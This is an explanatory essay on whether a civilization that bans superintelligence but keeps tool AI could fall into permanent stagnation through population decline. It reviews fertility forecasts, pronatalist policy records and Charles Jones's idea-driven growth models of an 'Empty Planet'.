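# Stagnation, population decline and unrecoverable collapse in a civilization that forgoes superintelligence

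## How a world without superintelligence could get stuck

Superintelligence means an AI system, so far hypothetical, that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Several AI companies aim to build one, and many scientists, campaigners and public figures want them to stop. Most of these critics would keep AI as a tool that predicts protein structures, reads medical scans or answers technical questions under human direction. A tool-only civilization is one that uses AI only as tools or narrow systems and never builds superintelligence.

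One objection to forgoing superintelligence is that a tool-only civilization might slowly decline. If too few people were born, there would be too few researchers to keep technology improving, and the society might dwindle or suffer a disaster from which nobody could rebuild. This objection is separate from whether governments could enforce the ban and whether superintelligence would be safe. It draws on the economics of growth and on longtermism, the view that the effects of present choices on the far future matter a great deal morally.

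### What a tool-only civilization permits and forbids

Aguirre (2025) set out one such plan in detail in *Keep the Future Human*. He is a physicist who directs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies. He sorts AI systems by three properties: autonomy (how independently a system acts), generality (how many kinds of task it can take on) and intelligence (how well it performs them). He wants to prevent artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as a system that combines all three at or above the level of top humans. Above all, he wants to prevent a runaway from AGI to superintelligence.

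Aguirre would rely mainly on hard caps on computation to prevent superintelligence. No AI model could draw on more than 10^27 FLOP in total (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation) or run faster than 10^20 FLOP per second. No developer had reached the first cap when he wrote, and he meant both as starting values that regulators could adjust. For AGI, he proposes starting with liability law, because legislators can change it faster than they can set up a regulator. Anyone who built or ran a system with all three properties would be liable for its harms regardless of fault, while makers of systems that lack one of the properties could claim ordinary, fault-based liability. He does not think liability is enough to prevent large-scale harm, and wants comprehensive regulation with tiered licenses to follow. Developers at the top tier would have to give quantitative guarantees of safety and controllability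 before they built a system.

Aguirre would still allow narrow systems of superhuman skill, such as the Go-playing program AlphaGo, as well as general systems that answer questions without acting and general systems at human level. Engineers could also combine such systems into a larger one that is general and highly capable, provided that people can monitor how the parts work together. He expects these tools to speed up science and medicine and to deliver almost everything that people want from AGI. But he asks that humans stay "deeply and centrally involved" and keep the key decisions. That condition matters for the objection because, if every research project needs people to choose the questions and judge the results, the number of people sets some limit, perhaps a loose one, on how much research a tool-only civilization can do.

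The Future of Life Institute published the one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence on 22 October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that the work will be safe and controllable, and strong public support for it. The institute lists about 134,000 signatures. Hardin (2026), writing for the institute in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks, a somewhat lower bar than the usual one. Hardin describes the alternative as controllable tools for specific problems in health, energy and education.

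*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) restricts designs as well as levels of ability. It would bar developers from building systems that replicate themselves, improve themselves autonomously, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction. The rule on self-improvement would block one obvious way for AI research to grow beyond what its human staff can do.

Most of these proposals are conditional. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the Statement, describes it in Hardin's announcement as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures first. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, calls it a global ban and contrasts it with the temporary pause that campaigners sought in 2023. Both readings fit, because the Statement sets conditions for lifting the prohibition but no date. Aguirre also allows that humanity might later choose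 to build a controllable AGI, or even to hand over more to machines, once it has the scientific understanding and has held a global discussion. Bill Joy, then chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, came closer to a permanent ban in *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000), which urged humanity to give up whole lines of research, including work on intelligent robots.

The objection applies most strongly to a permanent ban, which gives slow processes such as population decline unlimited time to unfold. It also applies to a conditional ban. If the ban remains in place until scientists learn how to make superintelligence safe, and the number of scientists is falling, it could last for a very long time.

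### The claim that stagnation would be perpetual

*Longtermists should worry about AI not being developed*, a 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good, makes the starkest version of the objection. It claims that a future without advanced AI would mean perpetual technological stagnation. The post counts any agentic system that can plan and has strategic awareness as advanced AI, a threshold well below superintelligence.

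The writer starts from the longtermist premises that future people count morally, that there could be an enormous number of them, and that people alive now can affect how their lives go. On these premises, humanity should aim beyond survival, for a technologically mature civilization that has mastered biology, secured itself against natural dangers and settled other stars. The writer thinks this is practically infeasible without advanced AI, for several reasons. Some scientific projects might take unaided humans millennia. Managing biotechnology, deflecting asteroids and preventing ecological collapse may require more prediction and coordination than humans are capable of. Running self-replicating probes and governing settlements light years apart would almost certainly require autonomous agents.

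Without such systems, the writer argues, people might live on Earth for another 100,000 years at roughly today's level of welfare, until a supervolcano or an asteroid wiped them out. The writer considers that loss nearly as bad as extinction and concludes that a moratorium on AI also carries a serious risk. The essay recommends advancing beneficial AI while building safeguards against harmful kinds.

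The writer grants 100,000 years, enough time for twenty successive projects of 5,000 years each. Even slow progress could go very far in that time, planetary defense included. Perpetual stagnation would follow only if progress stopped almost completely, or if something ended civilization before slow progress got far enough. The writer offers no mechanism for a halt, with no estimate of how many researchers there would be and no account of how discoveries build on one another. The better versions of the objection fill this gap with demography and growth economics.

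### The chain of claims

Put together from the work of several people, the fuller argument has six steps.

1. Fertility stays low. The total fertility rate, which is the number of children a woman would have over her life at current birth rates, remains below the replacement level of about 2.1 across most of the world, and each generation is smaller than the last.
2. Research input falls. A smaller workforce contains fewer researchers once the share of people who do research can rise no further, and AI tools do not make up the difference.
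3. Ideas dry up. Each advance takes more research than the one before, so a shrinking research effort brings progress close to a halt.
4. Society stays for a long time at a dangerous level of technology. It can make nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens, but it never develops good defenses against them.
5. Sooner or later a disaster destroys industrial civilization.
6. The survivors and their descendants fail to rebuild.

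The Stanford economist Charles Jones supplied the growth theory behind the early steps of this scenario in *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022). In his model, a shrinking population can lead to living standards that level off while the population gradually disappears. The philosopher William MacAskill gave stagnation a chapter of *What We Owe the Future* (2022), in which he worries that a society stuck at a dangerous level of technology would keep running risks that further progress might have removed. Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell modeled the same worry in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024) and found conditions under which faster growth lowers the total risk that humanity faces. In a series of posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, Luisa Rodriguez judged it unlikely that even a very severe collapse would lead directly to extinction. The philosopher Nick Bostrom classed permanent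 stagnation as an existential catastrophe.

Forgoing superintelligence does not cause low fertility, which began long before anyone proposed a ban. But if a shrinking population produces fewer researchers, forgoing superintelligence removes one possible substitute for them. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether tools under human direction could make up for the missing researchers. If they could, population decline would be a much weaker argument against relying on tools alone, though it might remain a problem for other reasons.

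Several of the steps can also happen without the ones before them. A nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could cause civilization to collapse next year, before any decline in population or research. Progress could slow without any fall in population if new ideas became so hard to find that a constant number of researchers achieved less and less. A falling population need not reduce research, at least for a while, if a larger share of people become researchers. Failure to rebuild requires an earlier disaster, but it depends much more on what the disaster destroyed than on the birth rate beforehand. Earlier population decline might still make rebuilding harder by leaving fewer survivors who know how to run what remains.

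The longer a civilization stagnates, the more time there is for a catastrophe to occur. Suppose the hazard rate, the chance of catastrophe per year given that none has happened yet, stays constant at *h*. The chance of at least one catastrophe within *t* years is then 1 − e^(−*ht*). With *h* at 0.1 percent, a figure chosen only for illustration, the chance is about 10 percent over a century, 63 percent over a thousand years and more than 99.9 percent over ten thousand. At any constant rate above zero, catastrophe becomes nearly certain given enough time. This conclusion depends on the rate staying constant, and writers disagree about whether a stagnant society would face a higher, lower or falling hazard.

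The probability of the full sequence is the product of the probabilities of its six steps, so if each has a 70 percent chance given the ones before it, the sequence has about a 12 percent chance. The total chance of an unrecoverable collapse is higher, since disasters can also cause one by the shorter routes. Those routes count against the tool-only course only if superintelligence would have prevented such collapses.

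### Plateau, shrinkage and unrecoverable collapse

The chain can also stop early, and it can end in any of three conditions. In a plateau, technology and living standards barely advance for a long time, while population and industry do not decline. In shrinkage, the population falls generation after generation, whether or not the remaining people stay prosperous. In an unrecoverable collapse, humanity loses industrial civilization and the survivors' descendants never regain it.

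Whether any of these belongs with extinction depends on the definition. Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), counts as existential any risk that threatens either the early extinction of intelligent life from Earth or a permanent and drastic loss of its potential for a desirable future. He divides such catastrophes into four classes:

- human extinction;
- permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, meaning a level of productivity and control over nature close to the highest feasible;
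- flawed realization, in which humanity reaches maturity in a form that is dismally and irremediably bad;
- subsequent ruination, in which it reaches maturity with good prospects and later ruins them.

Permanent stagnation in this scheme includes plateauing and unrecovered collapse, along with recurrent collapse, an endless cycle of falling and rebuilding.

The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe more briefly, as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) sorts the cases by what becomes locked in: a world without humans (extinction), a world without civilization (unrecoverable collapse), or a civilization that survives in a terrible form "with little or no value" (unrecoverable dystopia). A comfortable plateau fits none of these neatly, though it might still count under his general definition if it permanently closed off humanity's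 potential. The Forum essayist says indefinite stagnation "definitely" qualifies and credits Ord with the definition, but the quoted wording is Bostrom's, and Bostrom's scheme supports the claim much more directly.

| Outcome | Population | Technology | Bostrom's class | Ord's type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Roughly steady | Barely advances | Permanent stagnation, if it never ends | None that clearly fits |
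| Shrinkage | Falls each generation | Levels off or declines | Extinction if it runs to zero; permanent stagnation if it leaves a small remnant that never advances | Extinction if it runs to zero; otherwise unclear |
| Unrecoverable collapse | Falls sharply, then stays low | Lost and never regained | Permanent stagnation | Unrecoverable collapse |

Stagnation, population decline and collapse are existential catastrophes only if they are permanent. Under the EA Forum wiki's definition, a collapse is existential only if it is both global and irreversible, while a global but reversible collapse is merely a global catastrophe. For a collapse to be irreversible, something lasting must prevent recovery. In an interview with the Los Angeles Review of Books, Ord gives the example of a catastrophe that collapses civilization and also ruins the environment. By the same standard, three centuries of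 stagnation followed by a recovery would be a great loss but not an existential catastrophe.

Slow decline is harder to classify than a sudden disaster. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) favors a definition based on expected value, the probability-weighted average value of possible futures. A catastrophe is existential if it destroys a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future, and she regards both 50 and 90 percent as reasonable readings of "large". One version she considers compares the prospects at two dates, which would suit a decline spread over generations. Her examples include a war or pandemic after which advanced civilization never re-emerges, and extreme climate change that permanently and massively cuts the number of people the Earth can support without making extinction more likely. A permanent, large fall in population could therefore be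 an existential catastrophe even if the remaining people lived well. That conclusion depends on the view that total welfare is what matters, and Greaves notes that other views of population ethics may judge even extinction differently. This kind of disagreement affects a plateau more than a collapse, so the Forum post *Existential risk is badly named and leads to narrow focus* proposes discussing extinction and stagnation separately.

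## How far the world's population could shrink

Most writers who argue from population decline start with the UN's fertility forecasts. The UN's *World Population Prospects 2024* projects that the world's population will grow from 8.2 billion in 2024 to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then fall to 10.2 billion by 2100. It puts the chance of a peak within this century at 80 percent; the UN's estimate a decade earlier was about 30 percent. Women now have 2.3 children on average, one fewer than around 1990, and more than half of all countries have fertility below 2.1.

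Population keeps growing for decades after fertility falls, because the large generations born earlier are still reaching childbearing age. Demographers call this momentum. The UN expects the number of women aged 15 to 49 to rise from nearly 2 billion to about 2.2 billion in the late 2050s, and it attributes 79 percent of the growth it projects through 2054 to today's youthful age structure. Momentum also prolongs decline. After a long period of low fertility, a country has few young women, so its population keeps shrinking for decades even if each of them has 2.1 children.

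In 63 countries and areas, home to 28 percent of humanity, the population peaked before 2024, while in 126 others it will probably grow past 2054. The UN projects that the population of China, the largest of the countries already shrinking, will fall from 1.4 billion in 2024 to 633 million in 2100, according to AP's *World population is projected to grow from 8.2 billion* (2024). Most of the remaining growth will come from Africa, whose share of the world's people will rise from 19 percent in 2025 to 26 percent in 2050, according to the IMF's *The Debate over Falling Fertility* (2025).

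The UN has lowered its long-range population projections several times. Its 2019 edition had the population at 10.9 billion in 2100 and still growing. The 2022 edition was the first to project a peak this century, at 10.4 billion in 2086, and the 2024 edition lowered the peak to just under 10.3 billion and moved it to 2084, according to Our World in Data's *Peak global population and other key findings* (2024). The 2024 edition cut the figures for Asia, Africa and Latin America but raised those for Europe and North America. The energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie expected a new edition in July 2026, but in November the 2024 edition was still the newest on the UN Population Division's website.

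### Forecasts below the UN's

Other forecasters expect an earlier and lower peak. The Wittgenstein Centre, a demographic institute in Vienna that builds its projections around education levels, estimated in its 2024 update that the population would peak at about 10.1 billion around 2080 and fall to about 9.9 billion by 2100. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington expects a steeper decline. Its researchers forecast fertility from women's schooling and access to contraception, and expect both to spread quickly. In a 2020 *Lancet* study, they projected that the population would fall to 8.8 billion by 2100, and The Week (2024) reported their newer estimate of a peak of about 9.5 billion in 2061. In a 2024 *Lancet* study, they forecast that fertility would be below replacement in 155 of 204 countries by 2050 and in 198 by 2100, when the world average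 would be about 1.6 births per woman.

In *Terra Incognita* (2026), the economists Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick say they think the population will peak at about 9 billion around 2056, nearly three decades before the UN's date. According to *Czy ludzkość przestała się rozmnażać* (2026), an article about the paper in the Polish magazine CHIP, they tested the UN's projections against registered births in 37 countries, each with more than a million people and records that the UN itself considers at least 90 percent complete.

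| Forecast | Peak | Year of peak | Population in 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Nations, central path | 10.3 billion | mid-2080s | 10.2 billion |
| Wittgenstein Centre | 10.1 billion | about 2080 | 9.9 billion |
| IHME | 9.5 billion | about 2061 | 8.8 billion (2020 study) |
| Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick | 9 billion | about 2056 | not given here |
| United Nations, low-fertility scenario | 8.9 billion | 2053 | 7.0 billion |

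Recent data from China support the lower forecasts, though not the lowest. Wood Mackenzie's *Falling fertility rates threaten long-term energy demand* (2026) reports a record low of 5.6 births per 1,000 people in 2025, between the UN's central projection of 6.2 and its low scenario of 4.7. China's population was also 9.6 million below the UN's 2024 projection, a gap of less than 1 percent after only a year or so. In Latin America, too, official birth counts are falling far short of forecasts, according to Fernández-Villaverde in Penn Today's *Peak population may be coming sooner*. He believes the UN overestimates fertility in many countries, although he concedes in The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Demographic winter is coming* that the data are fragile. Many of the countries with the highest fertility, which matter most for the peak, register births poorly.

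Researchers also disagree about whether world fertility is already below the replacement rate. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick say that it probably is as of 2026, and Fernández-Villaverde told Thompson in an interview, *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Probably Think*, that it fell below replacement in 2023. The IMF, using UN figures, projects that it won't fall below 2.1 births per woman until around 2050.

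Much of that gap comes from the replacement threshold. It exceeds two children per woman because slightly more boys than girls are born and because some girls die before they can have children. The familiar figure of 2.1 applies to rich countries with low child mortality. For the whole world, *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (Aris, 2026) reports an estimate of about 2.20 from Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick, while the American Academy of Actuaries puts it around 2.3. World fertility is now about 2.2 or 2.3, so a small change in either number determines whether it is above or below replacement. The threshold should fall toward 2.1 as child mortality drops in poorer countries, so the difference matters less in the long run than the level at which fertility settles.

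### What happens if fertility stays low

Every population projection to 2100 depends on an assumption about long-run fertility. UN demographers assume that once a country has completed its transition from large families to small ones, its fertility will fluctuate around a long-run average. This implies a partial recovery for very low-fertility countries such as South Korea. They assume that fertility in Africa will keep falling, from almost 4 children per woman today to less than 3 in 2050 and close to 2 by 2100. In the UN's central projection, the world average reaches about 1.8 in 2100. The nearly flat population at that point therefore reflects population momentum and the timing of Africa's transition, and if fertility stayed at 1.8, the population would keep falling.

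If fertility stays constant at *f* births per woman and replacement is 2.1, each generation is *f*/2.1 times the size of the last. After *n* generations, a population that starts at *P* numbers about *P* × (*f*/2.1)^*n*. At a fertility rate of 1.6, each generation is 0.76 times the size of the one before, so 10 billion people become 7.6 billion, then 5.8 billion, then 4.4 billion. The population would reach 1 billion after about eight and a half generations, or roughly 250 years if a generation lasts 30 years. Another 250 years would bring it to 100 million. The world last had 1 billion people around 1800 and 100 million well over two thousand years ago.

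| Lasting fertility | Each generation relative to the last | Time to fall from 10 billion to 1 billion | Time to fall to 100 million | Where fertility is near this level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 0.86 | 450 years | 900 years | World average in 2100 on the UN's central path |
| 1.6 | 0.76 | 250 years | 500 years | United States, Mexico |
| 1.2 | 0.57 | 120 years | 250 years | East Asia |
| 1.0 | 0.48 | 90 years | 190 years | Colombia, Thailand |

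Longer lives would slow the population's fall at first, because more generations would be alive at once. But unless people also had more children, each generation would still be smaller than the last by the same proportion, so the decline would resume at the same pace from a higher level.

The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but people disagree about whether fertility could stay so low for centuries. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick find no sign of a floor so far. Their statistical model of fertility in 236 countries and territories since 1950 separates a trend common to all of them from trends specific to each. The common part peaked in 1978. Country-specific trends now drive the decline, and 219 of these are negative, with none leveling off. Fertility has fallen most steeply in low- and middle-income countries and among poorer and less educated women, so the decline is hard to explain as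 a by-product of wealth. Mexican women had about seven children each in 1970, around two in 2014 and 1.6 in 2023, according to Scientific American's *What Falling Global Birth Rates Really Mean for the Future*. Pielke's *The Global Fertility Crisis is Worse than You Think* lists Colombia at 1.06 children per woman, Iran at 1.44 and Turkey at 1.48.

Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick show with a worked example that fertility can fall far without most people changing their behavior. Take 100 women, of whom 15 have no children, 10 have one, 60 have two, 10 have three and 5 have four. They average 1.8 children. Now suppose 26 have no children, 23 have one, 46 have two, 5 have three and none has four. The average drops to 1.3, although about three quarters of the women have exactly as many children as before. Changes by a minority of women should in principle also let fertility recover quickly,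 but Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick see nothing in an economy that would push it back up to 2.1. Partly because none of the usual explanations fits the pattern, they speculate that modern life, with its large organizations and formal credentials, makes it harder to have a third child and easier to have none.

They expect a small rebound from tempo effects: when women postpone having children, births drop at first, but some of them happen later. Beyond that, they guess that fertility will stay near 1 in East Asia, around 1.2 in Latin America and perhaps 1.5 in Northern Europe, with only very religious societies sustaining 1.8. They write "We do not know" about whether fertility will recover further, and add that AI or shifts in the make-up of the population could change everything.

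### Spears and Geruso's long-run scenarios

Dean Spears and Michael Geruso, economists at the University of Texas at Austin, have done the most to extend these projections past 2100. Their book *After the Spike* (2025) is named for the shape of the world population graph. Population stayed low for most of history, shot up within a few centuries and will fall about as steeply if people everywhere go on choosing small families. Spears and Geruso see no automatic mechanism that would stop the fall at a comfortable level. They note that in countries with good records since 1950, women's average number of lifetime births has never returned to replacement after dropping below about 1.9. Lifetime births are a better measure than the yearly rate because postponed births do not distort them, but the evidence covers only a few decades and mostly rich countries.

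In a 2024 paper in *PLOS ONE*, Spears, Geruso and two colleagues found that if low fertility persisted, the whole period in which more than 2 billion people were alive would last about 400 years. With long-run fertility of 1.2, only about 26 billion more people would ever be born, according to AEI, a Washington think tank. About 120 billion people have been born already, so they would make up four fifths of everyone who will ever live. If each generation is a fixed fraction *r* of the size of the last, the total is finite, and all generations from the first onward add up to 1/(1 − *r*) times the first. That is about 4.2 times the first generation for fertility of 1.6, and 2.3 times for fertility of 1.2.

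Spears and his colleagues also modeled recoveries. If fertility eventually returns to replacement and stays there, the population stabilizes at a size that depends on when the return begins. By the arithmetic above, a world that started at 10 billion and spent four generations at 1.6 children per woman would settle at about 3.4 billion, while one that spent eight generations at that rate would settle at about 1.1 billion. The population would grow back only if fertility then rose above replacement.

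Longtermists are concerned with what happens if the population becomes very small. In their chapter on depopulation and the far future, Geruso and Spears (2023) say that a flourishing future needs a complex global economy that endures over the next few centuries and a population large enough to survive threats that could wipe out a smaller one. They argue that fertility rates now normal in much of the world could endanger both. How far the population might fall is a separate question from how many people an advanced economy needs and how a smaller population affects growth.

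### Could high-fertility groups reverse the decline?

A common reply to Spears and Geruso is that people who want large families will come to make up most of the population. The economists Jason Collins and Lionel Page made this case in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely in the foreseeable future* (2019). They replaced the UN's assumption of a fixed long-run average fertility with a model in which children partly take after their parents in how many children they have, through genes or upbringing. People from large families then make up a growing share of each generation, which raises average fertility. Collins and Page concluded that the world's population would grow larger than the UN expected.

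*Intergenerational transmission is not sufficient for positive long-term population growth* (2022), published in *Demography* by Samuel Arenberg and colleagues, including Spears and Geruso, disputes the idea that selection for high fertility will prevent long-term population decline. For that to happen, some group must keep its fertility above replacement over many generations and pass on its way of life to enough of its children. Large families tend to run in families, but the link is weak. Demographers usually find correlations of about 0.1 to 0.2 between the number of children people have and the number their parents had. Fertility has also fallen for well over a century in many countries, even though children from large families outnumbered the rest throughout that time.

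In a simple model, 1 percent of 10 billion people belong to a group whose women have three children each, while women outside the group, including those who leave it, have 1.6. Since replacement takes about 2.1 children per woman, each generation of the group produces 3/2.1, or 1.43, times its own number, so the group grows only if it keeps more than 70 percent of its children. If it keeps 90 percent, the world's population still falls for about eight generations, to roughly 2 billion, before the group's growth reverses the decline. If it keeps 65 percent, the group shrinks too, and the world's population never recovers.

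Some real groups do much better than this hypothetical one. Amish women in the United States and Haredi Jewish women in Israel have about six children each, and most of their children stay in the community. At 85 percent retention, such a group would multiply about 2.4 times each generation, so 400,000 people, roughly the number of Amish today, would become a billion in about nine generations. But the group would have to maintain both its fertility and its retention for more than 250 years, while growing from a small minority supported by a modern economy to a large part of humanity. The trends that Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick found in 219 countries and territories give reason to doubt that high fertility would last that long. Even if it did, the argument against a tool-only civilization would still partly hold, because Amish children normally leave school after the eighth grade, and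 a world repopulated by groups like theirs might have plenty of people but very few researchers.

Selection therefore makes extinction through low fertility much less likely than simple arithmetic implies, because one sufficiently fertile and cohesive group is enough to stop the decline. It does much less to prevent the population from falling far and staying low for centuries.

### What governments have achieved

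The number of governments with policies to raise birth rates grew from 19 in 1986 to 55 in 2015. Spending on these policies has had some effect, but a small one for its cost. Poland spends 3.5 percent of GDP on them and Hungary 5 percent, with only modest gains, according to the Prindle Institute, an American center for ethics. Hungary's fertility rose from about 1.2 in 2011 to about 1.6 in 2021, then fell to about 1.4 by 2024. Poland's rose for two years after the government introduced a large child benefit in 2016, but had dropped to about 1.1 by 2024. These trends do not show what would have happened without the spending, which may have prevented a steeper decline or brought forward births that parents had already planned.

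Coercion has raised fertility briefly and caused great suffering. Romania banned abortion for most women in 1966, and fertility rose from 1.9 to about 3.7 births per woman the next year. Over the following years, women found ways around the ban and fertility fell most of the way back, while many women died from illegal abortions. According to a Prindle Institute article, such restrictions do not durably raise births and may even lower them later.

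The commentator Pueyo names Georgia as an exception to the record of failed attempts to raise birth rates. In 2007 the head of the Georgian Orthodox Church promised to personally baptize every third or later child of a married Orthodox couple, and births rose soon afterward. Other things changed in Georgia at the time, so the size of his influence is uncertain. Israel is rich, yet its fertility has stayed well above replacement, at nearly three children per woman, and its secular Jewish population also has more children than most Europeans. Culture can evidently keep fertility high in a modern economy, but no government has shown how to create such a culture.

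To end the decline in a society with a fertility rate of 1.6, a policy would have to raise births by about 31 percent and keep them there. Smaller gains would slow the decline. If the rate rose permanently to 1.8, the population would take about 450 years to fall tenfold, instead of about 250. A few decades of disappointing subsidies are weak evidence about what governments might try over several centuries, especially once shrinking populations became an obvious emergency. But they also give no positive reason to expect that governments would succeed.

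### Is the decline too slow to matter?

The blogger Scott Alexander accepts much of the demography but doubts that it deserves great concern. In *Slightly Against Underpopulation Worries* (2022), he argued that the world's population will not fall to worrying levels within the next century, and that by the time it could, technology will probably have changed the world so much that today's projections are irrelevant.

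The forecasts support his first point. Even in the UN's low-fertility scenario, the world has 7.0 billion people in 2100, about as many as in 2011. The UN also expects people aged 65 or older to outnumber children under 18 by the late 2070s, so the workforce, which supplies researchers, will start to shrink before the total population does.

His second point is much weaker in a debate about forgoing superintelligence. Advanced AI is the most obvious candidate for a technology that might make demographic forecasts irrelevant within a century, and a tool-only civilization has given up its most powerful form. It could still hope for medicine that extends women's fertile years or tools that take over much of the work of raising children. A 60-year ban would span two generations, which at a fertility rate of 1.6 would cut the population by about 42 percent once momentum has run out. Under a permanent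 ban, the decline could run for the full 250 or 500 years, though people would also have that long to reverse it.

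## Why fewer people may mean an end to economic growth

Weil (2024) notes in *Replacement Fertility is Neither Natural nor Optimal nor Likely* that technological progress is the only source of very long-run growth in nearly every economic model, and that in those models it comes from people who think of new things. Growth economists worry about population decline because a shrinking population has fewer such people every year. The loss of workers does not in itself make anyone poorer, because a country whose population halves also has half as many people to feed and house.

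### Why the number of people matters

Most inputs to production are rival, meaning that one person's use of them interferes with another's. Two machinists can't turn different parts on the same lathe at the same time. Ideas are non-rival, so once a chemist has worked out how to make a vaccine, every factory in the world can use the method without leaving less of it for the others.

The economist Paul Romer built a theory of growth on this difference in 1990. A firm that wants to double its output needs twice as many workers and twice as many machines, but it can keep using the same blueprints. If the blueprints improve as well, output more than doubles. Average income therefore depends on the number of machines per person but on the total stock of ideas, because any number of people can use the same idea. A larger population also produces more ideas, as long as the share of people who do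 research stays the same.

Ideas cross borders, so the population of any one country matters much less for growth than the combined population of all the countries that create ideas, which may one day mean the whole world. Japan's population has been shrinking since 2012 and Italy's since 2014, but both can still adopt what the rest of the world invents. If the population of the whole world shrank, there would be no outside source of new ideas.

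### The idea equation

In *The End of Economic Growth?*, Jones (2022) applied the standard models of idea-driven growth to a shrinking population. Economists had nearly always used these models with constant or growing populations. In his simplest version, output is A^σ × N, where N is the number of people, A is the stock of ideas and σ (sigma) measures how strongly ideas raise output. Income per person is A^σ. Everyone produces both goods and ideas, and the model has no machines or land. The population falls at a constant yearly rate η (eta), so after *t* years it is N0 × e^(−η*t*), where N0 is today's population.

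In the older models, by Romer and others around 1990, the growth rate of A is α × N, where α (alpha) is a constant. A steady population then produces steady growth forever, and a shrinking population produces shrinking growth. Suppose income per person now grows by 1 percent a year and the population falls by 1 percent a year. Growth slows to 0.37 percent after a century and 0.05 percent after three. These ever smaller gains add up to a finite total, and income approaches a ceiling:

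y* = y0 × e^(g/η)

Here y0 is today's income per person, g is its growth rate today and y* is the level it approaches but never passes. If g and η are both 1 percent, y* is about 2.7 times today's income.

Jones himself helped to develop the newer, semi-endogenous models, in which ideas get harder to find as people discover more of them. The idea equation becomes:

growth rate of A = α × N^λ × A^(−β)

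The exponent λ (lambda) describes how well people's efforts add up. At λ = 1, twice as many people make twice as many discoveries in a year. Below 1, they make less than twice as many, for example because some of them solve the same problem. The exponent β (beta) sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. At β = 3 and λ = 1, an economy that has doubled its technology needs eight times as many people to keep technology growing at the same rate. Jones took his values from Bloom and colleagues, who used case studies of research to estimate β at about 3 if λ is 1, or about 2 if λ is 0.75.

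Steady growth in this model requires a growing population. In the long run, income per person grows at γ times the rate of population growth, where γ (gamma) equals λσ/β and measures the overall advantage of size. γ is roughly one third in both of Jones's sets of values, so if the population grew by 1 percent a year, income per person would grow by only about a third of a percent a year.

What happens when the population shrinks follows from a rearrangement of the idea equation. Each year, A^β increases by an amount proportional to N^λ, so A^β is a running total of all the research ever done. If the population falls at the rate η, all the research still to come adds up to 1/(λη) years of research at today's pace. With λ at 1 and a decline of 1 percent a year, that is 100 years. People in a shrinking world would never do more research, over the whole of the future, than today's population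 would do in the next century if it kept its size. Since research has a limited total, income again has a ceiling:

y* = y0 × (1 + g/(γη))^(γ/λ)

With g and η at 1 percent and β = 3, this is (1 + 3)^(1/3), or 1.59 times today's income. With β = 2 and λ = 0.75, it is 1.91 times. Jones rounds these to gains of 60 to 90 percent, compared with 170 percent in the older model. In both models, knowledge and living standards level off while the population shrinks toward zero, which Jones calls the Empty Planet result.

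The ceiling depends on g and η only through their ratio, so halving the rate of population decline raises it as much as doubling initial growth. Jones (2020), in an earlier draft of *The End of Economic Growth?*, started from 2 percent growth instead of 1 and got ceilings of 7.4 and 1.9 times today's income. The table applies Jones's formulas to three rates of decline, with initial income growth of 1 percent a year. The ranges in the newer model come from his two sets of values for β and λ.

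| Population decline per year | Ceiling, older model | Years to get halfway | Ceiling, newer model | Years to get halfway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 7.4 times today's income | 250 | 1.9 to 2.5 times | 85 to 133 |
| 1% | 2.7 times | 97 | 1.6 to 1.9 times | 49 to 73 |
| 2% | 1.6 times | 41 | 1.4 to 1.5 times | 28 to 40 |

Jones reports that income would take 85 to 133 years to get halfway from its current level to its ceiling in the newer model, and about 250 years in the older one. He gives these half-lives for a population decline of 1 percent a year, but his formulas produce them for a decline of half a percent. At 1 percent, the half-life in the newer model would be 49 to 73 years.

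A population decline of 0.5 percent a year corresponds to lasting fertility of about 1.8 children per woman, and a decline of 0.9 percent to about 1.6. Weil associates a 2 percent decline with one child per woman and an average maternal age of 35 at birth. These rates would have to last for centuries to produce the Empty Planet result, and Geruso and Spears (2026), in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, consider persistent low fertility likely. Jones does not present his result as a forecast, and he lists several developments that could overturn it, including AI that raises the output of ideas enough to make up for a smaller population and medicine that reduces mortality to zero.

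### Constant and shrinking populations

Income grows much more in the long run if the population stays constant than if it keeps shrinking. A constant population adds the same amount of research each year. With β = 3 and λ = 1, income after *t* years is y0 × (1 + 3g*t*)^(1/3), which has no upper limit. Growth slows from 1 percent today to 0.25 percent after a century and 0.03 percent after a thousand years. After 100 years, income is 1.59 times today's level, which is the most it could ever reach if the population shrank by 1 percent a year.

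| Years from now | Income, constant population | Income, population shrinking 1% a year | Size of the shrinking population, starting at 10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.36 times today's | 1.30 times today's | 6.1 billion |
| 100 | 1.59 | 1.43 | 3.7 billion |
| 200 | 1.91 | 1.53 | 1.4 billion |
| 500 | 2.52 | 1.58 | 67 million |
| 1,000 | 3.14 | 1.59 | 450,000 |

After 50 years the shrinking population is less than 5 percent poorer than the constant one, and after a century it is about 10 percent poorer. After 500 years it is 37 percent poorer, and the gap keeps widening.

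Even with a constant population, the economy would seem stagnant to the people living in it. In this model, income takes 233 years to double and almost 900 to triple. But after 100,000 years, the span that the Effective Altruism Forum essay allowed for a world without advanced AI, income would be about 14 times today's level. At least on Jones's assumptions, then, perpetual stagnation in the strict sense requires a population that keeps shrinking.

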